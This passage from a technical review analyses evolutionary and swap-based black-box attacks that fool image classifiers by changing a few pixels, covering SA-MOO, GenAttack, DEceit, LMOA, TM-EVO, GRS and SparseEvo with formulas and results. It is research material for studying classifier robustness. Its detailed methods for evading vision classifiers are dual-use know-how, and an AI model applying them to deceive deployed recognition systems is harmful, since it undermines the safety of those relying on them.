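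With a fixed p_m, success rates ranged from roughly 15% to 40% for targeted attacks and from 50% to 75% for untargeted ones. Mutation size accounted for most of this spread, while p_c had little effect. With the schedule, the ranges narrowed to about 40–45% and 77–82%. With 100 images, the sampling error is up to ten percentage points either way, so the differences between the scheduled settings may be chance, but the spread under a fixed p_m is too large to be chance.

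The starting value hardly matters under the schedule, probably because most queries swap a single pixel whatever the setting, and the settings differ only in a short opening phase. Even the largest starting value, 0.5, begins by replacing 6 of the 24 pixels and is down to one after a fifth of the budget. By contrast, a fixed p_m between 0.1 and 0.5 replaces between 2 and 12 pixels in every mutation.

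Williams and Li set p_m to 0.2 for targeted attacks and 0.4 for untargeted attacks, with p_c at 0.1 for both. They attribute the dominance of p_m to the population of only two candidates, which soon become nearly identical, after which only mutation can produce anything new. The result may not hold for a search with dozens of candidates.

### Which candidates survive

The ranking rules had a larger effect than any setting in the grid. Williams and Li compared them with Pareto dominance, the usual rule in multi-objective optimisation. Here, one candidate Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both loss and ℓ2 size and better on at least one of them.

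| Network | Attack | Success with priority rules | Success with Pareto dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adversarially trained network | targeted | 44.2% | 8.6% |
| First adversarially trained network | untargeted | 84.4% | 82.5% |
| Second adversarially trained network | targeted | 39.1% | 8.8% |
| Second adversarially trained network | untargeted | 76.9% | 74.0% |
| Ordinarily trained network | targeted | 83.3% | 8.4% |
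| Ordinarily trained network | untargeted | 85.4% | 84.3% |

(For the two adversarially trained networks, the caption of the original table has the targeted and untargeted results the wrong way round. The text of the paper makes clear that Pareto dominance ruined the targeted attacks.)

An invented generation shows how Pareto dominance can go wrong. None of its four candidates fools the classifier yet:

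| Candidate | Loss | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Parent 2 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Child 1 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Child 2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

The priority rules keep child 1 and parent 2, which have the lowest losses. Under Pareto dominance, all four candidates are equally good, since each has a smaller size than every candidate with a lower loss. The search can keep only two, and Pareto dominance doesn't favour child 1, so the search can discard the candidate that has made the most progress towards a wrong label and keep smaller ones with higher losses. A larger population would reduce this problem because it could hold all four.

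An untargeted attack may need so few improvements that it can succeed even after losing some, whereas a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 has to accumulate many within 1,000 queries. This would explain why only the targeted attacks collapsed, though Williams and Li did not test it. Pareto dominance still lowered the success rate of an untargeted attack on an ordinarily trained ImageNet ResNet from 97.6% to 86.3%, with 150 pixels and 5,000 queries.

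In targeted attacks on the first network, Pareto dominance also produced larger alterations than the priority rules. It changed 23.5 pixels on average, compared with 18.4, and its average ℓ2 size was 21.1, compared with 11.9. The ℓ2 sizes are useful only for comparison with each other, because changes between −1 and 1 in the three colour channels of 24 pixels can't have a Euclidean length above √72, or about 8.5.

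The success rate does not seem to depend on having a second candidate. When Williams and Li added the priority rules and the value 0 to Sparse-RS, which keeps only one candidate, the targeted success rate on the first network was again 44.2%.

### Why greedy swaps make progress

Before SA-MOO's first success, its best candidate never gets worse, as in Sparse-RS. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a simple model of why this matters so much. Suppose that γ of the image's N pixels are helpful. Each helpful pixel in the support lowers the margin by the same amount, all other pixels do nothing, and the attack succeeds once the support contains r helpful pixels. This model is additive, and it assumes that each pixel already has its best colour.

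Say that j of the k pixels in the support are helpful. A single random swap improves the candidate only if it drops an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one. There are k − j unhelpful pixels to drop among the k in the support, and γ − j helpful ones to add among the N − k outside it. The probability of an improvement is therefore

p_j = (k − j)/k × (γ − j)/(N − k).

Greedy acceptance rejects every other swap, so the search waits at level j until an improvement comes along, which takes 1/p_j steps on average. It then moves to level j + 1 and never falls back. Adding up the waiting times from a start with no helpful pixels gives the expected number of steps:

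E = Σ k(N − k) / ((k − j)(γ − j)), summed over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1.

A CIFAR-10 image has N = 1,024 pixels. Suppose the budget is k = 20 pixels and the attack needs r = 10 of the γ = 50 helpful pixels. Finding the first helpful pixel takes 20 × 1,004 / (20 × 50) ≈ 20 steps. The sixth takes about 30 and the tenth about 45, because fewer helpful pixels remain outside the support and more of the pixels inside are worth keeping. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps.

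A search that accepts every swap, with no information about which pixels help, drifts between supports that are each no better than a random draw. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 of the 20 pixels, and the chance that a particular ten are all helpful is at most (50/1,024)¹⁰. The chance that a support succeeds is therefore at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, so the search needs at least about 7 × 10⁷ steps on average. An exact calculation for random supports gives about 2.5 × 10⁸ steps. The greedy search proposes the same swaps but collects its ten helpful pixels one at a time, whereas this search must hold all ten at once by chance.

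*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also tested greedy acceptance on real networks, with a swap search that takes its proposals from the gradient. When the search accepted every candidate instead of only better ones, robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 settings and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on five ImageNet networks. On an ordinarily trained ImageNet network with 50 pixels, it rose from 3.3% to 27.3%. These effects are large but far smaller than in the model, as expected when the gradient supplies some of the information that blind proposals lack.

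### Why good enough is much cheaper than best

The 300 steps depend on the attacker needing only ten helpful pixels out of fifty. An earlier version of the formula, by Croce and colleagues, covers the case in which every pixel in the support must be helpful (r = k). With the other numbers unchanged, the search then takes about 2,070 steps. If the whole image also has only 20 helpful pixels, the search must find the single best support, which takes about 32,000 steps. More than half of these are spent on the last swap, which takes 20 × 1,004 = 20,080 steps on average because only one combination of drop and addition works.

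Theoretical work on evolutionary algorithms has found the same bottleneck. In *Improved Runtime Results for Simple Randomised Search Heuristics on Linear Functions*, Neumann, Pourhassan and Witt (2020) studied a search that flips one or two entries in a string of n 0s and 1s to minimise a weighted sum while keeping at least a given number of 1s. They proved that the search finds the exact optimum in an expected number of steps proportional to n² in the worst case. This happens when only one 1 and one 0 are misplaced, and the search has to pick exactly that pair out of all possible pairs. For n = 1,024, n² is about a million.

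An attacker rarely needs this many queries, because any support that pushes the margin below zero is enough. Croce and colleagues used their formula to work out when random swaps need fewer queries than measuring the effect of every input value separately and then changing the best ones. Measuring every value takes about 150,000 queries for a 224 by 224 colour image. If the attack has to change 150 values, random swaps are expected to need fewer queries once any 150 of the best 1,000 are good enough.

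The additive model also accounts for the shrinking swaps in Sparse-RS. In the 20-pixel example, compare the chance that a swap improves the candidate when it replaces one pixel and when it replaces five:

| Helpful pixels in the support | Swap of one pixel | Swap of five pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 17% |
| 9 | 2.2% | 0.9% |

Early in the search, the candidate has almost no helpful pixels to lose, and a large swap amounts to several attempts in one query. Later, a large swap nearly always removes helpful pixels along with the useless ones. This fits the finding that large constant swaps lower the success rate, while small ones mainly waste queries.

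### How closely real networks fit the model

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured the correlation between the effect of a swap and the summed effects of its two halves on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet networks. The measurements were taken just before step 1,000 of a search, on 64 images per network that the search had not yet broken. The correlation was 0.95 for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and 0.98 to 1.00 for the others.

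This supports one of the model's assumptions, that dropping one pixel hardly alters the effect of adding another, but the evidence has gaps. If dropping a pixel usually matters much more than adding one, the sum of the two effects can closely track the effect of the swap even when the estimate for the added pixel is badly wrong. Interactions too small to show up in measurements of single swaps could also build up over the dozens of swaps that separate a random support from a successful one, and Sparse-RS replaces many pixels at once in its early stages.

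The model's other assumptions are cruder. It treats pixels as either useless or equally helpful, whereas real pixels vary in strength, and it ignores the need for a suitable colour at each position. If only one of the eight extreme colours worked at each helpful pixel, a search that picks colours at random would need 2,400 steps instead of 300. The actual slowdown appears to be smaller. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, new pixels with a colour chosen by the gradient were 1.3 to 3.0 times as likely to improve the candidate as pixels with a random colour.

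Improvements are also rarer on some networks than in the 300-step example, where 2% to 5% of swaps help. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* estimated the share of random swaps that would lower the margin if each new pixel had the colour suggested by the gradient. This share was 0.2% on the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, 0.9% to 1.8% on the nine adversarially trained ones, and 5% to 16% on the ImageNet networks. At 0.2%, an improvement takes 500 steps on average. The estimates come from images that had survived almost 1,000 steps, so the rates on easier images are probably higher.

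A more basic difference is that a greedy search can get stuck in a real network. In the additive model, some single swap always helps until the attack succeeds. A search on a real network may reach a support that no single swap improves, even though a quite different support would fool the classifier. Results with a gradient-guided swap search suggest this happens. In 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 settings, two separate runs of 10,000 steps together broke more images than one run of 23,000 steps. An image counted as broken if either short run broke it. If the additive model were exact, the longer run should have done better, because it would have kept building on its gains instead of starting again from random pixels.

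## Restricting mutation to selected pixels

A swap keeps the number of changed pixels fixed, but it picks the new pixels at random. Many of them don't help the attack, so directing mutation toward useful pixels could reduce the number of queries. Several evolutionary attacks try to do this by confining mutation to part of the image, removing useless noise afterwards, or favouring some pixels over others. Their gains are easier to judge against attacks that hardly restrict mutation.

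### Mutation that can reach the whole image

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a genetic algorithm for targeted dense attacks. It limits the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation (to 0.05 for CIFAR-10 images with values from 0 to 1) but not the number of pixels changed. Each of its six candidates starts with random noise on every colour value. In each generation, the best candidate survives and five children replace the rest. A child takes each value from one of two parents. Mutation then adds noise to each value with a probability of 5%, which changes about 154 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

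Fitness depends only on the class scores, so if ten of a child's 154 new changes help enough to make it the best candidate, the other 144 survive too, even if they have no effect or do slight harm. GenAttack doesn't need to remove them, because the ℓ∞ size is the same whether one value is at the cap or all of them are. It reached the target class on 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images, with a median of 804 queries. The useless changes are a problem only when the attacker counts changed pixels or measures the ℓ2 size.

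Larger images are a problem because they contain so many values. The ImageNet network Inception-v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, and the basic version of GenAttack needed a median of 97,493 queries to fool it. Two modifications cut the median to 11,081, and the success rate was 100% with and without them. The first draws the noise on a coarser grid and enlarges it to the full image, so that neighbouring pixels change together. The second starts with a mutation rate of 50% and lowers it by a tenth each time the best fitness has not improved for 100 generations, down to a minimum of 10%. The size of each mutation shrinks in the same way.

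Alzantot and colleagues added both modifications at once, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the ninefold saving. The coarse grid restricts the pattern of the noise, but every pixel still changes, so the method is useless for a few-pixel attack.

*POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) proposes a genetic algorithm that begins with less noise. On ImageNet, each candidate starts with random changes at 5,000 to 15,000 scattered points, or 10% to 30% of the 50,176 pixels. Crossover takes the noise at each pixel from one parent or the other. Mutation multiplies the noise at a few pixels by random factors between 0 and 2. As printed, the mutation formula cannot add noise to an unchanged pixel, because any multiple of zero is zero.

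When mutation is restricted to selected pixels, a candidate can gain noise at new positions only through crossover. In a population of 50 random candidates, almost every pixel carries noise in at least one of them, so crossover can initially draw on nearly the whole image. Once the noise at a pixel has disappeared from all candidates, it cannot return.

POBA-GA leaves the size of the perturbation out of the fitness until the attack succeeds, then subtracts a penalty for it. It succeeded on 95% to 98% of the images on three ImageNet networks. The first success took about 470 to 540 queries on average, and the full run took about 3,600 to 3,800, so most of the queries went into shrinking perturbations that already worked. A heavier penalty and 54,000 queries shrank them much further, to roughly a twentieth of the earlier reported size per pixel, without lowering the success rate.

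### The smallest change on a chosen set of values

A simple model shows what an attacker gives up by leaving parts of the image alone. Suppose that the margin is linear in the change δ:

m(δ) = m₀ − ⟨w, δ⟩ = m₀ − Σ wᵢδᵢ

Here m₀ is the margin of the original image, and the weight wᵢ is the effect of changing value i by one unit. An attack that can change only the values in a set S must make the sum over S reach m₀.

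By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most ‖w_S‖₂ times the ℓ2 size of the change, where ‖w_S‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in S. It is also at most ‖w_S‖₁ times the ℓ∞ size, where ‖w_S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest sizes that bring the margin to zero are therefore

smallest ℓ2 size = m₀ / ‖w_S‖₂  and  smallest ℓ∞ size = m₀ / ‖w_S‖₁.

The attack reaches the ℓ2 minimum by changing each value in proportion to its weight, and the ℓ∞ minimum by changing every value in S by the same amount, each in the direction that helps the attack.

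For example, an image might have 100 values and a margin of 1, with a weight of 0.4 on each of five values and 0.05 on each of the other 95.

| Values the attack may change | Smallest ℓ2 size | Smallest ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| all 100 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| the five strong ones | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| three of the strong ones | 1.44 | 0.83 |
| the 95 weak ones | 2.05 | 0.21 |
| five of the weak ones | 8.94 | 4.00 |

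The attack in the last row is impossible if image values lie between 0 and 1, because no value can then change by 4. Limiting the attack to the five strong values raises the ℓ2 size by only 14% but more than triples the ℓ∞ size. An attacker who wants a small Euclidean length therefore loses little by changing only well-chosen pixels, but one who wants every change to stay faint loses a lot.

No row has a smaller perturbation size than the first, because an unrestricted attack can use every perturbation available to a restricted one, whatever the classifier. The same is true of attacks on scattered pixels compared with attacks on square patches. Papers on restricted attacks still report smaller perturbations because real searches stop long before they reach the optimum.

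Suppose a search changes all 100 values by the same amount and, within its query budget, finds the right direction for three of the five strong values and 57 of the 95 weak ones, or 60% overall. The wrong changes cancel most of the right ones and leave a net weight of 0.4 + 0.95 = 1.35. Each value must then change by 0.74, which gives an ℓ2 size of 7.4. A search limited to the five strong values has only 32 combinations of directions to try, so it soon finds the right one and ends with an ℓ2 size of 1.12, less than a sixth as large.

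The advantage should therefore shrink as the query budget grows, and eventually reverse. It also depends on which pixels the mask keeps. In the additive model of the previous section, a search that needed ten of the image's 50 helpful pixels took about 300 steps. If a mask removes half of the image but keeps 40 of the helpful pixels, the same formula gives about 190 steps. A random mask of that size would keep about 25, and the search would take about 340 steps. With 12 helpful pixels left it would take about 1,150 steps, and with nine it could never succeed.

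### Pixel caps and attention maps

*A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues, 2020) presents DEceit, an attack that limits the number of pixels but lets the search choose them. It uses differential evolution and, like the one-pixel attack, represents each candidate as a list of pixel positions and colour changes. The list can have as few as ten entries or as many as one for every pixel in the image. Each child is the average of its parent and a mutated candidate, and the search switches at random between a small and a large scale factor.

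Its main use is a universal attack, in which a single perturbation must work on many images. The fitness is the number of images, out of a sample of 20,000, whose predicted label changes. With 50 candidates and 50 generations, one search needs about 50 million runs of the network, though the attacker can reuse the result without further queries. The table gives the share of 50,000 other ImageNet images whose label changed.

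| Pixels allowed | Largest change per value (out of 255) | VGG16 | Inception V3 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 | 46.79% | 44.23% | 44.44% |
| 100 | 30 | 56.22% | 52.86% | 54.55% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 62.05% | 53.11% | 57.69% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 65.66% | 59.55% | 61.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 68.95% | 63.25% | 66.89% |
| 50,176 (all) | 10 | 83.96% | 83.03% | 84.96% |

(For GoogLeNet with 5,000 pixels, a figure caption in the paper gives 60%.)

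Only the last three rows use the same limit on the size of each change. In those rows, changing a tenth of the pixels had 72% to 78% of the effect of changing the whole image. In the upper rows, the attack can change fewer pixels but can change each one more, so those rows do not isolate the effect of the pixel count.

One experiment in DEceit compares searched pixel positions with fixed random ones. In one version, Ghosh and colleagues picked 200 pixels at random and let differential evolution choose only the colour changes. In the other, the search chose both the positions and the colour changes for ten pixels. The ten pixels fooled the network more often, under the same limit of 128 per value. Choosing the positions therefore helped more than having twenty times as many pixels, which agrees with the random mask's poor performance in the additive model.

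The absolute success rates call for more caution. For one-pixel attacks on individual images against Inception V3, Ghosh and colleagues report success rates of 46.12% for DEceit and 37.25% for the original one-pixel attack, but the 2025 repetition of the original attack reached only 7.1% on that network. It is also surprising that the ten-pixel universal attack reportedly changed the label of almost half of all images, since it makes the same changes to every image. Those changes were also faint, typically no more than about ten brightness steps per colour value, if the image-similarity scores in the results table follow the usual formula.

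An attacker can use another network to choose the region to mutate, rather than leaving the search to find it. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) does this in an attack called LMOA. The attack runs the image through SqueezeNet, a small network whose internals the attacker can inspect, and computes a class activation map, which highlights the regions that led the network to its label. It may then change only the values where the map is not zero, a generous threshold that leaves even regions with very little weight open to mutation.

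Within the permitted region, LMOA uses an evolutionary algorithm to lower both the true class's probability and the ℓ2 size of the changes. Each candidate has a string of zeros and ones that switches the changes on or off, and a list of numbers that sets their strength. With 50 candidates evolving for 200 generations, or 10,000 queries, the attack reduced accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 77.1% to zero for ResNet-101 and from 78.4% to zero for Inception-v3. The average ℓ2 sizes were 3.96 and 4.06, respectively.

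These results measure the method as a whole. To test the map separately, Wang and colleagues ran the same algorithm with and without it on one randomly chosen image. The version with the map produced visibly less noise after both 5 and 200 generations, though they give no measurements. The linear model predicts an effect in this direction for a search that stops early, but a single image is little evidence of how large the effect usually is.

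Another test in the same paper suggests that LMOA does stop early. The attack multiplies its initial random noise by 0.2, and without this step the final noise is much easier to see. If the search had come close to the best perturbation, the final noise would depend less on the initial noise.

An attention map can also miss useful pixels, because it marks the evidence for the current label, and an attack can succeed by adding evidence for another label elsewhere in the image. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's results on ImageNet give some idea of the mismatch, although they used a saliency map rather than an attention map. A mask that kept only the top tenth of that map would have removed more than three quarters of the pixels that their greedy search chose by measured effect.

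Researchers still use saliency maps to guide mutation. For example, *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) uses one to choose the image regions that a genetic algorithm alters. The attack makes a classifier perform a different task from its own.

### Removing noise that does nothing

A search can also let mutation add noise freely and then remove some of it afterwards. *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues, 2024) adds such a removal step to an attack on object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. The attack, TM-EVO, succeeds when the detector no longer finds any object with a confidence above 90%. It extends EvoAttack, which is derived from GenAttack and already confines its noise to the areas where the detector found objects.

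After each mutation, TM-EVO resets changed pixels to their original colours with a probability of 30%. It keeps the reset image only if the detector's average confidence is unchanged and the perturbation's ℓ0 and ℓ2 sizes have both fallen. If the search stalls for ten generations, the reset probability falls by 2%. Unlike a mask, this rule doesn't require guessing in advance which pixels matter, but checking the reset image takes an additional run of the detector.

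McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues compared the two attacks on ten pictures, with five runs per picture on each of two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN. Both attacks succeeded every time. TM-EVO changed 60.8% fewer pixels on average and took about the same time overall. The ℓ2 size of its perturbations was 30.9% smaller on Faster R-CNN. On DETR, it was nearly the same for everyday photographs and 10.2% larger for pictures of road traffic.

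The linear model describes this trade-off between fewer changed pixels and a larger ℓ2 size. But the clean-up step cannot have caused the increase directly, because restoring a pixel always reduces the perturbation's ℓ2 size. TM-EVO also has a new fitness function, which penalises both the number of changed pixels and the ℓ2 size, with weights that shift whenever the search stalls. This function may explain the larger changes on DETR and much of the 60.8%. Testing the new fitness function without the clean-up step would have separated their effects.

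Cleaning can also go too far, since an attacker who is already within the size limit gains nothing from removing more noise. For this reason, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, make the step conditional. Their genetic algorithm looks for one perturbation that works on many images, and cleans pixels only while the perturbation is over the limit. The fitness of a perturbation Δ is

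fitness = Γ(Δ) − λ max(0, ‖Δ‖ − ε),

where Γ is the rate of misclassification, ε is the size limit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The limit shrinks exponentially from 85 to 35 during the search and passes about 55 at the halfway point. A perturbation slightly over the limit loses a little fitness instead of being thrown out. The search does not automatically carry its best candidate forward, because a candidate that met last generation's limit may break the new one.

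After 64 generations, the perturbation lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% for GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% for ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. These figures measure the combined effect of the penalty, the cleaning and several other changes.

In one run in the paper, misclassification rose only from 51.56% in the first generation to 54.69% in the last, which would be 33 and 35 images out of 64, while the noise became much fainter. The initial random noise already caused nearly all of the misclassification, and the search mainly removed noise that was unnecessary. An attacker who sees only labels can rely entirely on this kind of removal by starting from an image that the classifier already gets wrong.

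### How closely to follow a ranking

A mask gives every excluded pixel a mutation probability of zero. A milder approach keeps all pixels available but mutates the promising ones more often. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures how strong this preference should be, using a gradient-guided swap search called GRS. The search needs full access to the network, which most evolutionary attacks do not have, but the results are relevant to any attack that ranks pixels by a gradient.

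GRS uses the gradient to score pixels for adding to or dropping from the support. The add score of an unchanged pixel is the fall in the margin that the gradient predicts if the pixel takes its best extreme colour. The drop score of a pixel in the support is the part of the current reduction in the margin that the gradient attributes to it. GRS rescales each set of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then proposes adding an unchanged pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's rescaled add score and T is the temperature. For drops, it reverses the sign of the rescaled score, so the pixels with the smallest contributions are the most likely to be dropped.

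A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a temperature close to zero always selects the top pixel. At a temperature of 4, a pixel four standard deviations above the mean is 2.7 times as likely to be proposed as an average one. At a temperature of 1, it is 55 times as likely.

At a low temperature, the search benefits more from a good ranking than it would at a high temperature, but it also loses far more from a bad one. If the scores are normally distributed and every helpful pixel scores one standard deviation above the mean, then at a temperature of 4 the search proposes helpful pixels 1.24 times as often as a random search does. At a temperature of 1, it proposes them 1.65 times as often. If the ranking is misleading and every helpful pixel scores one standard deviation below the mean, these factors drop to 0.75 and 0.22.

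The next table compares three ways of choosing new pixels in GRS. The two networks are adversarially trained ResNet-50s for ImageNet, and the attack could change 50 pixels in 10,000 steps. The percentages are robust accuracies on 500 images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Choice of new pixels | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| temperature 4 | 7.4% | 7.8% |
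| temperature 1 | 13.0% | 11.0% |

When mutation followed the pixel ranking loosely, the attack succeeded on seven more images than with random choice on one network and one more on the other. Following the ranking closely, at the low temperature, led to 21 and 15 fewer successes than random choice, respectively. The small gain may be overstated because the same images were used to choose the best of several settings, but the loss is too large for that to explain.

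The ranking is unreliable for the highest-scoring pixels. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the 0.1% of pixels with the highest add scores, about 50 per image. The gradient predicted that adding one of these pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding one raised it by 0.02 on the first network and 0.05 on the second.

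These predictions go wrong because the colour change is large and the slope can change along the way. For example, if changing a pixel by an amount t altered the margin by −0.08t + 0.13t², the initial slope would predict a fall of 0.08 for a full change of 1, but the margin would rise by 0.05. In general, the prediction error for a three-channel pixel is at most 3λ/2, where λ bounds how fast the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. Choosing a high-scoring pixel is therefore safe only where λ is small, but on these networks the steepest pixels also had the most strongly curved responses.

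A few extreme scores can also concentrate the search on very few pixels. On the adversarially trained convolutional networks for ImageNet, 18% to 24% of the proposals went to the highest-scoring 1% of pixels even at a temperature of 4. At a temperature of 2 or less, the search was effectively limited to one to three of the 50,126 pixels. If changing those pixels does not help, the search can spend many steps on them without testing the rest of the image.

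GRS limits this waste by not proposing any pixel twice until it has accepted a swap. All three rows of the table use this rule. Without it, even the temperature of 4 did worse than random choice, leaving 10.0% and 9.2% of the images unbroken compared with 8.8% and 8.2%.

The ranking was less misleading on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Changing the top-scoring pixels lowered the margin by an average of 0.07 on one network and 0.11 on the other, although the drops predicted from the gradient were five to six times as large.

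On ImageNet, the ranking for dropping pixels was much more reliable than the ranking for adding them. Its rank correlation with the true effects (1 is a perfect ordering, 0 a useless one) was 0.63 to 0.65 on four adversarially trained networks, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for the add ranking. GRS therefore uses a temperature of 1 for drops. On these networks, dropping a pixel chosen this way lost 35% to 37% less of the progress on the margin than dropping one at random. At a temperature of 4, it lost only 13% to 14% less.

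The difference probably comes from how pixels enter the support. Greedy acceptance tests each swap on the real network, so many pixels in the support have a substantial effect, and the gradient is needed only to separate the strong ones from the weak. Most pixels outside the support have almost no effect, and their ranking is largely noise. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

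The pattern also doesn't hold for every network. On four of nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the add ranking was slightly or clearly better. On two networks whose training had included few-pixel attacks, both rankings favored the wrong pixels. For one of these, dropping pixels at a temperature of 1 raised the margin by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.22 for random drops, and lowered the estimated share of successful swaps from 2.6% to 1.3%.

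## Starting from a misclassified image and removing changes

Greedy swaps need class scores, which an attacker with decision-based access doesn't have. Until the label changes, every query returns the same answer, so selection cannot favor a candidate that has cut the margin from 1.0 to 0.1 over one that has made no progress. In the additive model, this raises the number of swaps needed to find ten helpful pixels from about 300 to about 2.5 × 10⁸.

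In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) reversed the search with their Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves it towards the original. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted attack starts from any image that the classifier assigns to the target class. The attacker can measure the distance to the original without a query, so the label is needed only to check that the image is still adversarial after each step. The attack is dense and reduces the ℓ2 size of the change.

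Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, applied the idea to few-pixel attacks. Their method, Pointwise, adds black and white specks until the classifier mislabels the image. It then goes through the changed pixels, restoring each one's original value if the label stays wrong, until it cannot restore any more. On an ordinary network for handwritten digits, the specks alone changed a median of 44 of the 784 pixels, and restoring pixels reduced this to 9. On a network trained to resist small ℓ∞ changes, the median fell from 13.5 to 4.

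### SparseEvo: a mask that only shrinks

Pointwise tests one value at a time, which is slow on large images. SparseEvo, the 2022 attack by Vo and colleagues, restores many pixels per query and keeps a population of ten candidates. Each candidate is a mask, a string with one bit per pixel. A 0 keeps the original pixel and a 1 copies the pixel at the same position from the starting image:

x̃ᵢ = (1 − vᵢ)xᵢ + vᵢx′ᵢ,

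where x is the original image, x′ the starting image and v the mask. The search never has to choose a colour, but it can use only the colours that the starting image happens to have. DevoPatch, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, describe, also copies pixels from another image, but it stores only two corners of a rectangle and so always produces a solid patch.

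A candidate's fitness, where lower is better, is the ℓ2 distance between x and x̃ if the label is wrong (or, in a targeted attack, is the target label), and infinity otherwise. To create the population, SparseEvo starts from a mask with a 1 wherever the two images differ. It makes each candidate by turning random 1s into 0s, 4 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet, and tries again if the image no longer gets the wrong label.

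In every round, SparseEvo recombines the best mask with two others to produce a child, then mutates the child by turning a small fraction of its remaining 1s into 0s. The child replaces the worst member of the population if the child's fitness is lower.

Suppose a picture of a cat has ten grey pixels, and the attack starts from an image that the classifier labels a truck. The two images differ by 0.5 at each pixel, so a mask with n ones has an ℓ2 size of 0.5√n. Unknown to the attacker, the label is "truck" whenever the mask contains pixels 4 and 9, or pixels 3, 6 and 8.

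```
pixel                 1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
best mask             1  0  1  1  0  1  1  1  1  0
after recombination   0  0  1  1  0  1  1  1  1  0
after mutation        0  0  1  1  0  1  0  1  1  0
```

Recombination has restored pixel 1 and mutation has restored pixel 7. The attacker runs the classifier once. The label is still "truck", so the child's fitness is 0.5√5 = 1.12. The best mask has a fitness of 1.32, and the worst, which has eight ones, has 1.41. The child replaces the worst mask and becomes the new best.

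### What one-way mutation gains and loses

Removing unnecessary pixels is much easier than finding useful ones. When only one swap could still improve a support of 20 pixels, finding it took about 20,000 steps. If a mask has 21 ones and only one is unnecessary, restoring one random pixel per query finds it in 21 queries on average.

Restoring a fixed fraction of the mask also makes the first stage fast. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, Vo and colleagues restore 0.1% of the remaining ones at a time. If every restoration succeeded, the mask would shrink from 50,176 ones to 1,000 in about 3,900 queries, while restoring one pixel at a time would take over 49,000.

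A simple model gives the best fraction of changed pixels to restore per query. If h of the changed pixels are essential, restoring a fraction μ of the changed pixels spares all h with a probability of about (1 − μ)ʰ, so the expected reduction per query is μ(1 − μ)ʰ. This is largest at μ = 1/(h + 1). With 25 essential pixels, restoring 4% at a time removes 1.4% of the changes per query on average, restoring 1% removes 0.8%, and restoring 20% removes less than 0.1%, because nearly every attempt fails. Vo and colleagues use 4% and 1% for untargeted and targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, and 0.4% and 0.1% on ImageNet. If h is taken to be the number of changed pixels left at the end, these rates are roughly a third to a sixth of the model's optimum, but the order of the four settings is the same.

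The drawback is that the search cannot undo a mistake. Suppose the next mutation in the example restores pixel 4. The child survives because pixels 3, 6 and 8 keep the label at "truck", and a later round restores pixel 9 as well. The search now cannot get below three pixels, since restoring any of them brings back "cat". It cannot reach the smaller solution, pixels 4 and 9, even if other masks in the population still contain pixel 4. Recombination, like mutation, can only remove ones from the best mask. Every successful child is therefore a reduced version of the best mask and replaces it, so a pixel that has left the best mask never returns.

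The population therefore soon consists of earlier versions of the best mask. This may be why population size made little difference when Vo and colleagues varied it, while the mutation rate mattered more.

SparseEvo seems to get stuck in practice. In targeted attacks on 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, the average share of changed pixels was 2.7% after 1,000 queries and 2.5% after both 2,000 and 20,000. Vo and colleagues also tried a mutation that can turn some 0s back into 1s, and found the one-way version marginally better. However, they tested this only on untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks, which end with about five changed pixels and so leave little room for improvement.

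### Results in 2022

Vo and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images, all correctly classified. The classifiers were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, for ImageNet. Targeted attacks tried all nine wrong classes for each CIFAR-10 image and five for each ImageNet image. Untargeted attacks started from black and white specks, as in Pointwise.

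They compared SparseEvo with Pointwise and PGD₀, an attack by Croce and Hein that needs full access to the network. PGD₀ follows the gradient and, after each step, keeps only the k largest pixel changes. The table gives the median number of changed pixels on the two ResNets, converted from the published proportions.

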